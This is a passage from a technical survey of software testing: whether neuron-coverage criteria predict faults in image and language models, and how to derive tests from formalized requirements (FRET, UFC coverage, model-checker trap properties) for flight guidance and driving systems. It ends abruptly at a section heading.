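Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared coverage with geometric diversity, which can be measured without running the network under test. Geometric diversity is the volume spanned by the images' feature vectors, and it is large when the images differ in many ways. For the 12-layer network and three versions of LeNet, its correlation with the number of faults was between 0.25 and 0.39 at every size. The correlation was always positive, though still weak on Chen and colleagues' scale.

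The comparison may favour geometric diversity, because the researchers used the same feature extractor to compute diversity scores and to group faults. To check for one form of this bias, they clustered the whole test set, including inputs the model got right, and found that suites covering more of these clusters did not expose significantly more faults. The advantage of diversity therefore did not appear to come merely from covering more clusters of any kind.

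Chen and colleagues counted altered inputs and misclassifications, while Aghababaeyan and colleagues counted groups of similar failures in unaltered images. The two studies also used different networks and sampling methods. Both still found coverage unreliable, so that finding is hard to attribute to one experimental design, at least for image classifiers of that period.

### Raising coverage on purpose

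Two early papers cast doubt on whether a criterion that ranks finished test suites badly can still help a tool find new failures. One is *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, published by Li and colleagues in 2019. According to Chen and colleagues' summary of this preliminary study of two datasets, searching for adversarial examples may do more to expose errors than structural coverage does.

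In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues published experiments on neuron coverage in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* According to Kim and colleagues, these experiments showed that raising neuron coverage can be counterproductive. It may lead a tool to generate less natural inputs, and coverage can even correlate negatively with fault detection. Unnatural inputs are a problem because a failure on a picture that no camera would take may reveal little about how the network behaves in use.

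Robustness is a property of the network rather than the test suite. A robust network keeps its correct answer when someone alters the input slightly. Dong and colleagues state their finding in the title of a 2019 paper, *There is Limited Correlation Between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. Aghababaeyan and colleagues cite a study in which retraining networks on inputs that improved coverage did not make them more robust to adversarial attacks. Kim and colleagues cite work in which higher coverage did not always go with a better model.

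The correlation is limited but not zero, and the outcome of retraining depends on the inputs and attacks that the researchers choose. These results support only the conclusion that a high coverage score is not evidence of a robust network. They do not rule out that some way of choosing tests by coverage could improve robustness.

### The dispute over NLC and diversity

Yuan and colleagues supported NLC with experiments of their own. They ranked several test suites in advance and checked which criteria reproduced the ranking.

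They ranked the 10,000 original test images first for diversity. The other two suites contained copies of only 100 of those images, with random noise added. The suite with 100,000 noisy images ranked second, and the one with 10,000 ranked third.

For faults, Yuan and colleagues ranked suites of adversarial examples above the ordinary test set, and the ordinary set above 1,000 images that they had altered as an attack would, but without changing the network's answers. Many criteria scored the adversarial suites above the ordinary set, but only NLC also scored the ordinary set above the harmlessly altered images. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the other criteria responded to the alteration itself and not to errors. They also used the criteria to guide a test generator. Kim and colleagues, who criticize other aspects of the work, consider that experiment properly designed.

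In 2026, the critics objected to the rankings themselves. They argued that coverage should reflect how broadly a suite exercises the network, and that a suite made up only of rare failing cases may be narrow. They also see value in altered images that leave the answer unchanged, because these lie closer to the boundary between two answers, where a later version of the network could go wrong.

Kim and colleagues tested the ranking against fault detection using 101 mutants, which are versions of a network with a planted mistake of the kind developers make. The ordinary CIFAR-10 test set detected 44 of them, and a harmlessly altered version of it detected 46. The difference is too small to show that altered images make better tests, but it undermines the assumption that they must be worse. The experiment may not match the original comparison exactly, because Kim and colleagues appear to have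 altered the whole test set, whereas the altered suite in the original ranking was a tenth as large as the ordinary one.

For the ranking by diversity, they compared the neuron outputs for the full test set with those for noisy suites grown from 100 images, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence averaged about 0.00006 when they picked the 100 images at random, as Yuan and colleagues had done. Taking all 100 from one cluster of similar images raised it to 0.011, nearly 200 times as large. A noisy suite can therefore produce much the same average pattern of neuron outputs as the full set.

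Even so, 100 photographs with added noise are less varied in content than 10,000 photographs, and an average can hide rare responses. The ranking is reasonable if diversity refers to what the pictures show, but much less secure if it refers to how the neurons respond, which is what coverage measures. Aghababaeyan and colleagues, who defined diversity by image features, had found no correlation between coverage and diversity in ordinary test sets.

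### Language models

Nearly all of this work concerned images. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, October 2026) reported a broad evaluation on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes each one using information from others. The study included encoders (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT), which turn a text into an internal representation; decoders (GPT-2 and Llama-2), which write text one token at a time; and T5, which combines the two.

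In four of the six tasks, the models chose a label: the topic of a news story, the sentiment of a film review, whether two questions mean the same, or how two sentences relate logically. The other two tasks were translation and summarisation. The researchers tested neuron, k-multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage, as well as NLC and NLC+, the version with Yuan and colleagues' update rule. They also tested causality-aware coverage, the share of connections between neurons for which a statistical test on the suite's outputs detects an influence. They left out sign-sign and top-k coverage because of the computation they require.

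A neuron in a transformer produces one output for every token, so Ren and colleagues averaged its outputs over the whole text. Averaging keeps the calculation manageable but can hide a strong response to a single word. Plain neuron coverage again came close to its maximum quickly. With a threshold of 0.25, a suite of 2,500 texts from a single class activated 99.9 per cent of BERT's neurons.

For the labelling tasks, the researchers took 5,000 texts that a model had labelled correctly and made two altered copies of the set. Small changes to letters or words left the model's answers unchanged in one copy and made them wrong in the other. In one pair of questions, for example, changing "How" to "Htow" had no effect, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" led the model to wrongly label the questions as equivalent. Adding either copy doubles the size of the suite, so comparing the two separates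 the effect of errors from the effect of size, as Chen and colleagues had done for images.

Almost all of the increase in coverage came simply from adding new texts. In the decoders, boundary coverage rose by 21.6 percentage points with the harmless changes and by 22.1 points with the harmful ones. Ren and colleagues estimated that errors added about another 0.3 percentage points, averaged over all criteria and model types.

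Some relative differences were larger than the average. At a threshold of 0.75, the decoders' neuron coverage rose by 1.9 points with harmless changes and by 4.1 points with harmful ones. Errors also raised strong activation and causality-aware coverage significantly more than harmless changes did in all three types of model. Some criteria therefore respond slightly to errors, but harmless changes can raise coverage too, so a tester cannot tell from a rise whether the new texts contain errors. NLC fell with both kinds of change.

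**Diversity.** For this part, Ren and colleagues used the ranking that Kim and colleagues had disputed in January. They compared the original texts with test suites made by slightly altering a small subset of them. In their tables, coverage gave the expected order in 44 of 55 settings. Boundary, strong activation and causality-aware coverage did so every time. NLC and NLC+ did so in only four of ten, and the averages printed for one of those four are in the wrong order. This weakens the case for NLC, because its inventors had used the same kind of ranking to argue for it.

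Most of the objections to that ranking do not apply to a further test, which compared coverage for 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 texts from the same class, and 5,000 texts split evenly between two classes. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 settings. In Llama-2, for instance, boundary coverage was 31.3 per cent with 2,500 texts from one class, 32.7 per cent with 5,000 from that class, and 45 per cent with 5,000 from two classes.

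Because the two larger suites were equal in size, this is good evidence that coverage can reveal a missing class. The claim that coverage does not measure diversity is therefore too sweeping, even though Aghababaeyan and colleagues found no such link for image features. Coverage is less useful in practice when the data are labelled, because a tester can count the classes directly. It could be more useful for choosing which unlabelled texts to label first, which is one of the uses Ren and colleagues suggest.

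The last experiment used coverage to guide test generation. Starting from 1,000 texts, a program replaced words with synonyms, changed tenses or repeated words until it had produced 10,000 new texts. Guided versions of the program kept any text that raised coverage and altered it again. Random changes produced 1,589 texts that made a model change its answer. Guiding the changes by neuron coverage produced 1,604, a difference that could easily be chance. Boundary coverage produced 1,815, strong activation coverage 1,801, and all three criteria together 2,045.

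The combined search therefore found 29 per cent more such texts than random changes did. For translation and summarisation, random changes lowered BLEU, a score for how closely a generated text matches a reference text, by 7.1 per cent, and the combined guidance lowered it by 10.7 per cent. The guidance also added running time. For the three criteria together, the researchers report about 265 seconds on the labelling tasks and more than two hours on the writing tasks.

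This is the study's best result for coverage, and it is consistent with the hope that coverage can guide a search even if it cannot measure the quality of a finished test suite. However, the guided search repeatedly altered the texts it kept, so they may have drifted further from the originals than randomly altered texts. Ren and colleagues suggest that guidance led to changes that disrupted the texts' meaning more than random changes did. If a text's meaning changes, a different answer may be correct, and a lower BLEU score against the old reference may not indicate a fault.

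The success rates for diversity were similar across models from BERT (110 million parameters) to Llama-2 (7 billion). But Llama-2 dates from 2023 and is far behind the strongest models of 2026. The errors were also limited to wrong labels after small edits and to translations or summaries that deviated from a reference. Ren and colleagues did not test whether coverage helps find false statements or harmful advice in a conversation, and they left prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a model's input, to future work.

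## From a written requirement to a list of situations to test

Testers can derive tests from requirements instead of relying on neuron coverage. They first translate a requirement from English into a formula with a single meaning. They then apply fixed rules to break the formula into test obligations, each of which is a situation that at least one test must produce.

### Writing requirements in structured English

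Few engineers write temporal logic fluently, so NASA's Ames Research Center developed the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET), which lets them write requirements in a restricted form of English called FRETish. *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET*, by Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues, describes how the tool translates each FRETish sentence into temporal logic, explains its exact meaning in words and diagrams, and lets the engineer try the formula in a simulator.

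The parts of a FRETish sentence come in a fixed order. It can begin with a scope, which is the mode of operation in which the requirement applies, and a condition that triggers it. Next come the component and the word "shall", then an optional timing, and finally the response that the component must produce. The flight guidance requirement from Whalen and colleagues fits this pattern:

```
whenever (!display & !autopilot) FGS shall
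at the next timepoint satisfy (autopilot => display)
```

FGS is the flight guidance system, "!" means not, "&" means and, and "=>" means if … then. FRET turns "whenever" into G with an implication and "at the next timepoint" into X. Writing FD for the flight director's display, AP for the autopilot, ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the result is the formula that Whalen and colleagues wrote by hand:

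G((¬FD ∧ ¬AP) → X(AP → FD))

If the sentence begins with "upon" instead of "whenever", the condition triggers the response only when it becomes true, or at the start of the run if it is already true then. Suppose both devices are off in the first two states of a run, and only the autopilot is on in the third. This run violates the "whenever" version, because both devices were off in the second state. It satisfies the "upon" version, which checks only what follows the first state. A NASA tutorial on FRET raises the same question about autopilot requirements in plain English. The original flight guidance requirement begins with "if", which FRET treats as a synonym for "upon", so an engineer who copied the wording would get the weaker version. It is also easy to leave out the timing by mistake, in which case FRET assumes "eventually".

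FRET has a ready-made formula for every permitted combination of fields and only fills in the variables. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, increased the number of combinations from 160 to 560, partly by adding "whenever". To check the new formulas, they generated more than 7,000 small random models and compared each formula's result with the result from a separate program that interprets the FRETish fields directly. The comparison exposed errors that the researchers had missed despite their experience with formal logic. For example, one formula imposed no constraint if a mode of operation never ended.

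FRET requires requirements to be written in FRETish rather than ordinary English. *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) lists the conversion into FRETish as a step that engineers still had to do by hand.

### Choosing between readings by example

A large language model can draft the conversion. In the paper that contains the rover example, Mavridou and colleagues proposed an assistant called REACT (Requirements Engineering with AI for Consistency and Testing), which has five modules:

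- **Author** writes several structured versions of a plain-English requirement, one for each way of reading it.
- **Validate** shows the engineer example runs on which the versions disagree, and discards the versions that conflict with the engineer's answers.
- **Formalize** translates the remaining version into temporal logic.
- **Analyze** looks for conflicts between requirements.
- **Generate Test Cases** derives tests from the formulas.

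REACT as a whole was still a proposal when Mavridou and colleagues published it in November 2025. They call their work a "research idea paper" and report no evaluation. However, working software exists for each of the five tasks. FRET already does the translation, and according to NASA it also detects conflicts between requirements and generates tests. In *Automating Requirements Formalization*, Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026) built and evaluated ARTEMIS, a tool that does the work described for Author and Validate. The new part of the proposal is the plan to join these functions in one assistant and pass its tests to an image generator, which would turn them into videos for testing perception networks.

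ARTEMIS uses a language model to split a requirement into parts and write several FRETish candidates for each part. In one of Lockheed Martin's aviation requirements, for example, the system "shall latch an autopilot pullup" if sensor readings exceed their limits under certain conditions. It is unclear when the pull-up must begin and how long it must last. The nine candidates for this phrase include "immediately", "at the next timepoint" and "eventually".

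The tool then looks for a run that about half of the candidates allow. Suppose it shows the engineer a run with no pull-up in the first state and a pull-up in the second. If the engineer accepts the run, "immediately" is wrong. If the engineer rejects it, "at the next timepoint" and "eventually" are both wrong. Because each answer removes about half of the candidates, three answers are enough to choose among the nine. An older method, which compares candidates in pairs, could need eight answers.

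Mendoza and colleagues tested ARTEMIS on 218 requirements for a medical ventilator, robots, aircraft and other systems. The requirements were often very ambiguous, and experts accepted up to 64 different formulas for a single ventilator requirement. ARTEMIS never needed more than 11 example runs to reach a formula that the experts considered plausible, while the older method needed up to 93. The runs were short, averaging about three states and three variables.

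These figures probably make the task look easier than it is. A program stood in for the engineer and answered every question according to an expert's formula, so it never misread a run or contradicted an earlier answer. The researchers also added the experts' formulas to the candidates, which guaranteed that a plausible one was always available. Without those additions, the language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, failed to produce a plausible formula for 14 per cent of the requirements, even after 1,000 attempts at each. Current models may do much better. But example runs can only help an engineer choose among the available candidates, and if the right one is missing, the engineer may end up with a wrong formula that agrees with every answer.

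A language model can also skip the formula and write tests directly from the English requirement. Folorunsho and Reza (2026), in *AI-Driven Test Case Generation from Natural Language Requirements*, surveyed 26 studies of methods that generate tests from plain English, with or without a language model. No method met all six of their criteria, which included handling ambiguity, linking each test to its requirement and avoiding invented content. A tester can easily miss that a fluent test does not match its requirement, and without a formula has no independent way to work out which situations the tests leave out.

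### Partial requirements for learned components

An engineer can formalise only what someone can state, and for a learned component that is usually only part of the intended behaviour. Mavridou and colleagues give the example "Always detect pedestrians". The network receives pixels, and nobody can write a formula that picks out exactly the pixel patterns that show a pedestrian, which is why engineers train a network to do it.

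Engineers therefore tend to write partial requirements, which are necessary but not sufficient for correct behaviour. *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (Arief, Khatim and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary service that diagnoses patients from medical images. The service must not return a diagnosis if the image quality is outside the range it was designed for. To make this measurable, the engineers use a neural network to give each image a blur score. The service abstains if the score is above 0.35, and it must abstain on every blurred image in the test set. The score of a blurred image must also stay above 0.35 if any of its pixel values change by up to 8/255 of their range.

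The main advantage of these requirements is that a tester can check them without knowing the correct diagnosis for any image. But a service that abstained on every image would also satisfy them, so developers still have to measure accuracy on images that doctors have labelled.

### Requirements with probabilities

A learned component will sometimes be wrong, so a requirement may have to state how often it must be right. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues added a probability field to FRETish for this purpose. They tried it on an aircraft perception system from the aerospace company RTX, which combines conventional sensors with learned ones during taxiing, take-off and landing. With one variable renamed, a requirement for detecting intrusions on the runway is:

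```
whenever incursion RunwayIntrusionDetector shall
with probability > 0.9999 within 10 ticks satisfy incursionDetected
```

FRET translates this into PCTL*, a temporal logic for systems whose future is uncertain:

P≥1[G(incursion → P>0.9999[F≤10 incursionDetected])]

P≥p[φ] means that the future satisfies φ with probability at least p, and F≤10 means within ten time steps. According to the formula, it is certain that whenever an incursion occurs, the chance of detecting it within ten steps is above 99.99 per cent.

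The position of the probability in a requirement changes what the requirement means. Suppose incursions happen on one flight in a thousand and the detector misses all of them. A requirement that the whole sentence "if there is an incursion, the detector reports it" be true with a probability above 0.99 would still accept this detector, because the sentence is true on the 99.9 per cent of flights that have no incursion. FRETish avoids this problem by placing the probability just before the timing, so it applies only to what must happen once the condition is true.

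The extended language could express 334 of the 391 requirements that the researchers collected from publications, a public benchmark and RTX. Most of the others needed features that FRETish lacks, such as a time window that starts in the future. It could express all 21 RTX requirements, but checking that the formulas matched the intended meaning took about 30 hours of discussion with a partner at RTX who already knew formal logic. Numbers can also be ambiguous or wrong. The English version of one requirement asks for a probability greater than "0.99%", while the formal version has 0.9999.

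A single test cannot show whether a system meets such a requirement, because the requirement allows occasional misses and one detected incursion is little evidence that it is met. To be 95 per cent confident that the detection rate is above 0.9999, a tester would need about 30,000 independent trials without a miss, and the trials would have to resemble real incursions. RTX avoided these trials by analysing the formulas on a probabilistic model of its system, but the result depends on how accurate the model's probabilities are.

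### Three levels of requirements coverage

Once a requirement is written as a formula, a tester can check which parts of it the tests have exercised. Whalen and colleagues define three levels of this coverage.

**Requirement coverage** needs one test for each requirement, in which the requirement is true. This is a very weak criterion. In the autopilot example, a test that never engages the autopilot meets it, and would pass even if the programmer had forgotten to connect the display to the autopilot.

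**Antecedent coverage** applies to requirements of the form G(A → B), where A is the antecedent. The test must satisfy the requirement and make A true at least once:

G(A → B) ∧ F A

This usually rules out tests in which the requirement never applies. But the antecedent of the autopilot formula is only that both devices are off. A test that keeps both of them off throughout makes the antecedent true and still never engages the autopilot. The engineer could prevent this by moving the engagement into the antecedent:

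G((¬FD ∧ ¬AP ∧ X AP) → X FD)

The two formulas express the same requirement, apart from details at the end of a run, but antecedent coverage requires a useful test only for the second.

**Unique-first-cause (UFC) coverage** adapts MC/DC to formulas about time. For each basic condition, the suite needs a run in which that condition makes the requirement true before any other condition does. For example, if a rover must eventually reach a cone or a flag, a run that reaches the cone in the third state and the flag in the sixth covers only the cone, because reaching the cone already satisfied the requirement. Covering the flag requires a run in which the rover reaches the flag first.

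### The rules for UFC coverage

UFC obligations follow mechanically from a formula's structure. For a formula A, let A⁺ be the set of situations in which a single condition makes A true, and A⁻ the set in which a single condition makes it false. The table shows how to construct both sets. In the middle column, *a* stands for each member of A⁺ in turn and *b* for each member of B⁺. In the right-hand column, they stand for each member of A⁻ and B⁻.

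| Formula | Obligations for true (⁺) | Obligations for false (⁻) |
|---|---|---|
| basic condition x | x | ¬x |
| ¬A | the members of A⁻ | the members of A⁺ |
| A ∧ B | a ∧ B, and A ∧ b | a ∧ B, and A ∧ b |
| A ∨ B | a ∧ ¬B, and ¬A ∧ b | a ∧ ¬B, and ¬A ∧ b |
| X A | X a | X a |
| G A | A U (a ∧ G A) | A U a |
| F A | ¬A U a | ¬A U (a ∧ G ¬A) |
| A U B | (A ∧ ¬B) U (a ∧ ¬B ∧ (A U B)), and (A ∧ ¬B) U b | (A ∧ ¬B) U (a ∧ ¬B), and (A ∧ ¬B) U (b ∧ ¬(A U B)) |

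The rules for "and" and "or" keep one condition from hiding the effect of the other. In "A or B", a tester can see the effect of A only while B is false, because a true B makes the whole formula true regardless of A. In "A and B", B has to be true, because a false B would make the whole formula false.

The rules for G, F and U also specify the order of events. To show that a condition helps make G A true, the run must satisfy A up to a state in which that condition is decisive, and continue to satisfy A afterwards. For F A, A must be false until the condition makes it true. "A U B" needs two kinds of run, one that shows what keeps A true while B is still false and another that shows what makes B true.

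A finished system should always satisfy its requirements, so Whalen and colleagues generate tests only from the "true" set of each requirement. They still need the "false" sets because negation swaps the two. An "if … then" also contains a negation, since A → B means ¬A ∨ B.

Rewritten in this way, the part of the autopilot formula inside G becomes:

FD ∨ AP ∨ X(¬AP ∨ FD)

The rule for "or" then gives four obligations:

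| | Display now | Autopilot now | Display next | Autopilot next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | off | off | on |
| 2 | off | on | off | on |
| 3 | off | off | off | off |
| 4 | off | off | on | on |

The useless test covers only obligation 3. Obligation 4 calls for the test an engineer would write by hand, which switches both devices off, engages the autopilot and checks that the display comes on.

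In obligations 1 and 2, the display is off while the autopilot is on. The requirement allows this because it applies only if both devices were off a moment earlier. But a well-designed system may never let this happen. In that case no test can cover these obligations, and the engineer learns that the system is stricter than the requirement. Whalen and colleagues' case study found a surprising number of obligations that no test could cover. Design choices of this kind explained many of them, but the exercise also revealed weaknesses in the requirements that the researchers had not known about.

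The rover requirement G(on_path → F cone) shows how the rules for time combine. It has two obligations. In one, the rover is on the path and later reaches the cone. In the other, it is off the path and never reaches the cone afterwards, so the requirement holds only because the rover has left the path. A tester who thinks only of successful journeys would probably miss the second case.

### Tests that end too early

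In the original rules, G, F and U refer to runs that never end. Suppose a warning light (a) or a buzzer (b) must be on until the pilot acknowledges the warning (c):

(a ∨ b) U c

UFC coverage requires a moment before the acknowledgement when only the light is on, another when only the buzzer is on, and a run in which the pilot acknowledges the warning. Whalen and colleagues discuss two tests for a formula of this form. In the first, both devices are on, then only the light, then only the buzzer, and then the test stops. In the second, both devices are on, and then the pilot acknowledges the warning.

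Under the ordinary finite interpretation, the first test violates the formula because the acknowledgement never comes, so the two tests cover only one of the three obligations. The first test still shows that either device is enough to meet the requirement while the pilot has not responded.

Whalen and colleagues therefore relax the part of an obligation that comes after the decisive state. Up to that state, the ordinary finite reading applies. After it, the weaker reading does, so a run that breaks off early can still count. "A until B", for example, then accepts a run in which A stays true to the end. For G, the obligation changes from A U (a ∧ G A) to:

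A U (a ∧ weak[G A])

Here "weak" marks the weaker reading. With this change, the two tests cover all three obligations. But a test can now count towards coverage even if the system would have violated the requirement a moment after the test stopped.

The change made no difference in the researchers' case study, because none of the 293 requirements for the flight guidance system used "eventually" or "until", though requirements for vehicles and robots often do. In *A Formal Analysis of Requirements-Based Testing*, Pecheur, Raimondi and Brat later revised and extended earlier work on deriving tests from LTL requirements and proved that their own rules are sound. FRET measures the tests it generates with a coverage metric called FLIP, and NASA cites their paper for this metric.

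### How the wording affects the list

For the 293 flight guidance requirements, requirement coverage and antecedent coverage each needed one obligation per requirement. UFC coverage needed 887, or about three per requirement. This is far fewer than the number of possible combinations of conditions, but the count depends on how much detail the engineers put into each formula.

Under one requirement, the system had to be active in independent mode. The engineers wrote "independent mode" as a single condition, although its definition combined six signals. The mode was on if the first four were all true or if the last two were both true. UFC coverage therefore required a test in which the mode was on, but not tests of the different ways to switch it on. When Whalen and colleagues added a requirement that defined the mode in terms of its signals, they got 13 more tests.

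They concluded that engineers should write requirements in terms of a system's inputs, or add requirements that define any internal terms. This advice is hard to apply to a camera-based system. "Pedestrian ahead" is also an abbreviation for a complicated condition on the inputs, but nobody can define it in pixels. UFC coverage can require a test with a pedestrian, but it does not specify which of the countless possible pictures of pedestrians to use. The rules also have no case for the probability operator P, so a tester would have to take the situations from the rest of the formula and decide separately how many trials each one needs.

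### A worked example for a self-driving car

Take the requirement that if another vehicle is within 10 metres (A), in front of the car (B) and in the same lane (C), the car must not accelerate (D). As a formula, this is:

G((A ∧ B ∧ C) → D)

Replacing the "if … then" gives:

G(¬A ∨ ¬B ∨ ¬C ∨ D)

The rule for "or" requires exactly one of the four terms to be true in each obligation. D means that the car does not accelerate, so ¬D means that it accelerates.

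| Obligation | Other vehicle | Car |
|---|---|---|
| ¬A, B, C, ¬D | in front and in the same lane, but more than 10 metres away | accelerates |
| A, ¬B, C, ¬D | within 10 metres and in the same lane, but not in front | accelerates |
| A, B, ¬C, ¬D | within 10 metres and in front, but in another lane | accelerates |
| A, B, C, D | within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane | does not accelerate |

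Under the rule for G, the car must also obey the requirement before and after the moment in question. Four conditions have 16 possible combinations of true and false, and UFC coverage requires only these four. Antecedent coverage would require only the last one, and a car that never moved would pass that test. To meet the other three obligations, the car must accelerate when one of the conditions for the ban is missing.

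The obligations treat "within 10 metres" as either true or false. A tester could cover both values with vehicles at 5 and 50 metres. If the car's sensors overestimated every distance by a metre, the car might accelerate with a vehicle 9.5 metres ahead, and the four tests could miss this. To find such errors, the tester needs another rule that requires distances close to the limit.

A more basic difficulty is that the tester cannot set D, because it is an output of the system under test. The tester can arrange A, B and C by placing another vehicle on the road, at least at the start, but the distance changes as soon as the car brakes or speeds up. Not being able to set D causes no problem in the last obligation, because the oracle checks D there. If the car accelerates, it has violated the requirement and the test fails.

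The first three obligations need the car to accelerate, which the requirement permits but does not make mandatory. A tester can make acceleration more likely, for example by starting the car well below the speed limit. If the car still keeps a steady speed, it satisfies the requirement, but the obligation remains uncovered. The car may be overcautious or have a good reason to hold back, and the tester needs another requirement to tell which.

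## Generating tests with a model checker

A test obligation describes a situation, but not the inputs that lead to it. A model checker can find those inputs if engineers have a formal model of the system, which precisely describes its possible states and how each input changes them. The model checker searches the model's reachable states for a run that violates a given formula, and returns any such run as a counterexample.

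Engineers usually use a model checker's counterexamples to find design errors. To get a test, they negate an obligation, which gives a formula that holds only if the situation they want to test never occurs. Whalen and colleagues call this formula a trap property, a term they take from a 1999 paper by Gargantini and Heitmeyer. A counterexample to a trap property is a run in which the situation occurs, so that run can serve as the test.

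### A small example

Suppose a cockpit has one button for the flight director's display and one for the autopilot. The model has three states and starts in state P. If the pilot presses neither button, the state stays the same.

| State | Display | Autopilot | Display button leads to | Autopilot button leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | on | on | P | Q |
| Q | on | off | R | P |
| R | off | off | Q | P |

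The requirement is again that if both devices are off, the display must be on at the next moment if the autopilot is. One of its four UFC obligations needs a state with both devices off, followed by a state with both on. The trap property is:

G ¬(¬FD ∧ ¬AP ∧ X(FD ∧ AP))

Under the full obligation, the requirement must also hold before and after this moment. The trap can omit this condition because this model always satisfies the requirement.

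From P, the model checker reaches Q after one press and R after two. A third press leads from R back to P and violates the trap. The counterexample is a complete test:

| Step | Pilot presses | Display should be | Autopilot should be |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | nothing | on | on |
| 1 | autopilot button | on | off |
| 2 | display button | off | off |
| 3 | autopilot button | on | on |

If a programmer forgot to connect the display to the autopilot, the software fails at step 3. *Requirements-Based Testing in a Model-Based World* (Heimdahl, Whalen and Miller, 2005) describes a nearly identical test that an analyst might write by hand.

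For the obligation in which both devices stay off, the model checker finds a run that waits for one step in R. The other two obligations require a state with the autopilot on and the display off. The model has no such state, so the model checker confirms both trap properties, and no test exists for either obligation.

Each trap comes from one condition in one requirement, and a tool can label the resulting test with both. Engineers can then trace the test to its requirement, as DO-178C expects.

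### When the search finds nothing

A model with 100 true-or-false variables can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ states, too many to visit one by one. Bounded model checking makes the search easier by considering only runs of up to k steps. It describes all of them in a single logical formula:

Start(s₀) ∧ Step(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Step(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ Wanted(s₀, …, sₖ)

Start is true when s₀ is a permitted initial state, Step when the model can move from one state to the next, and Wanted when the run meets the obligation. A solver looks for values that make the whole formula true. In the cockpit example, it finds none for k = 2, but for k = 3 it finds the three presses above.

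If the solver finds no solution, there is no test of that length, but a longer one may exist. Only a search without a length limit, or a proof that k steps are enough to reach every state, can show that an obligation is unreachable. If the tool runs out of time, the engineer has neither a test nor a proof that the obligation is unreachable, and must treat it as uncovered.

An unreachable obligation can mean that the system is stricter than the requirement, as in the cockpit example. It can also mean that the model is wrong, or that the model's assumptions about its surroundings exclude a situation that can really occur, as Heimdahl, Whalen and colleagues (2006) describe in *Testing Strategies for Model-Based Development*, a report for NASA.

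### Results on the flight guidance system

A flight guidance system compares an aircraft's position, speed and altitude with the desired values and generates pitch and roll commands. Whalen and colleagues modelled the part that decides which modes of operation are active. The model was similar to production systems from Rockwell Collins, an avionics company where two of the researchers worked. They had already verified that the model met all 293 requirements, so the tests were mainly useful for checking software built from it.

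They first used the model checker NuSMV to look for tests of at most five steps. Whenever it found none, they ran a search without a length limit, which proved the obligation unreachable every time. Of the 887 UFC obligations, 715 produced a test and 172 were unreachable. They then ran each test suite on the model and measured how much of its structure the tests exercised:

| | Requirement coverage | Antecedent coverage | UFC coverage |
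|---|---|---|---|
| Trap properties | 293 | 293 | 887 |
| Tests | 293 | 293 | 715 |
| Generation time | 3 minutes | 14 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Values of control variables reached | 37.2% | 98.8% | 99.1% |
| Transitions taken | 32.0% | 89.5% | 99.4% |
| Decision coverage of the model | 46.4% | 85.8% | 83.0% |
| MC/DC of the model | 0.3% | 23.9% | 53.5% |

Requirement coverage reached little of the model because most of the requirements have the form G(A → X B), and the model checker usually satisfied them by making A false. Antecedent coverage reached far more with the same number of tests.

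The stricter UFC suite achieved slightly lower decision coverage than the antecedent suite. Whalen and colleagues traced this to variables that the requirements did not mention, to which the model checker could assign any value. The values it assigned in the antecedent suite happened to exercise more decisions. A coverage difference of a few percentage points between two generated suites can therefore be due to chance.

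### What low model coverage reveals

The UFC suite met every reachable obligation but achieved only about half of the possible MC/DC of the model. Whalen and colleagues explain that such a gap may arise because the model contains behaviour that the requirements do not permit, because some requirements are missing, or because the coverage criterion is too weak. They add that even good requirements leave room for design details that requirements-based tests may not exercise. An analyst cannot identify the cause from the percentage alone and has to examine the unexercised parts of the model, much as DO-178C requires for code.

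On this system, part of the gap came from requirements that used short names for complicated conditions, as with "independent mode". Heimdahl and colleagues give another example, "when to turn the modes on". This condition is true if the display on the pilot's own side is on, the display on the other side is on, or the autopilot is engaged. The model checker can make it true in the same way in every test, so the tests may miss an error in the other two.

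The generated tests can also depend on how a tool represents a requirement. Heimdahl, Whalen and Miller translated the autopilot requirement into a small state machine that accepts exactly the runs that satisfy it, and proposed covering the paths through that machine. One translation program produced two states and four transitions. They report that another published method would produce nine states and 33 transitions for the same requirement, which would lead to a different set of tests.

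### Tests that take shortcuts

High coverage is useful only if the tests find faults. Heimdahl and colleagues made 100 copies of the flight guidance model and planted one small error in each, for example by replacing one variable with another or negating a condition. The error changed the behaviour in 72 of the copies. They then used NuSMV to generate test suites from the structure of the original model and compared them with 100 random tests.

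| Test suite | Tests | Faults found (of 72) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 | 66 |
| Every value of each control variable | 115 | 32 |
| Every transition | 313 | 64 |
| Decision coverage | 435 | 67 |
| Decision coverage, decision must be evaluated | 478 | 69 |
| MC/DC | 537 | 70 |
| MC/DC, decision must be evaluated | 334 | 72 |

The researchers' figures show that the generated suites did worse than random testing only for the two weakest criteria, although the researchers write that the suites did consistently worse. The stricter suites found slightly more faults, but with at least three times as many tests.

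The weak suites missed faults because their tests often reached a state without exercising the logic that normally leads there. An aircraft has two flight guidance systems, and the inactive one copies its state from the active one. The model checker often made the system under test inactive and used the link between the two to put it directly into the wanted state. When the researchers required the system under test to stay active, the suite for variable values found 46 faults instead of 32, but the transition suite found only one more than before.

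Engineers can rule out a shortcut by adding a constraint to the model, but only if they know the shortcut exists. Some constraints are also hard to write. Heimdahl, Whalen and Miller give the example of two altimeters that each report whether they are working. A realistic test may have to keep the two readings close together whenever both altimeters report that they are working, and limit how fast the altitude changes.

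A tool can also save effort by dropping tests that add no coverage. In the same experiment, this made the suites 82 to 94 per cent smaller on average, but they found 7 to 16 per cent fewer faults. Whalen and colleagues kept all 715 of their tests with this risk in mind. Neither study measured how many planted faults those 715 tests would find, so the evidence that UFC coverage produces good tests is still indirect.

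### Generating tests from contracts

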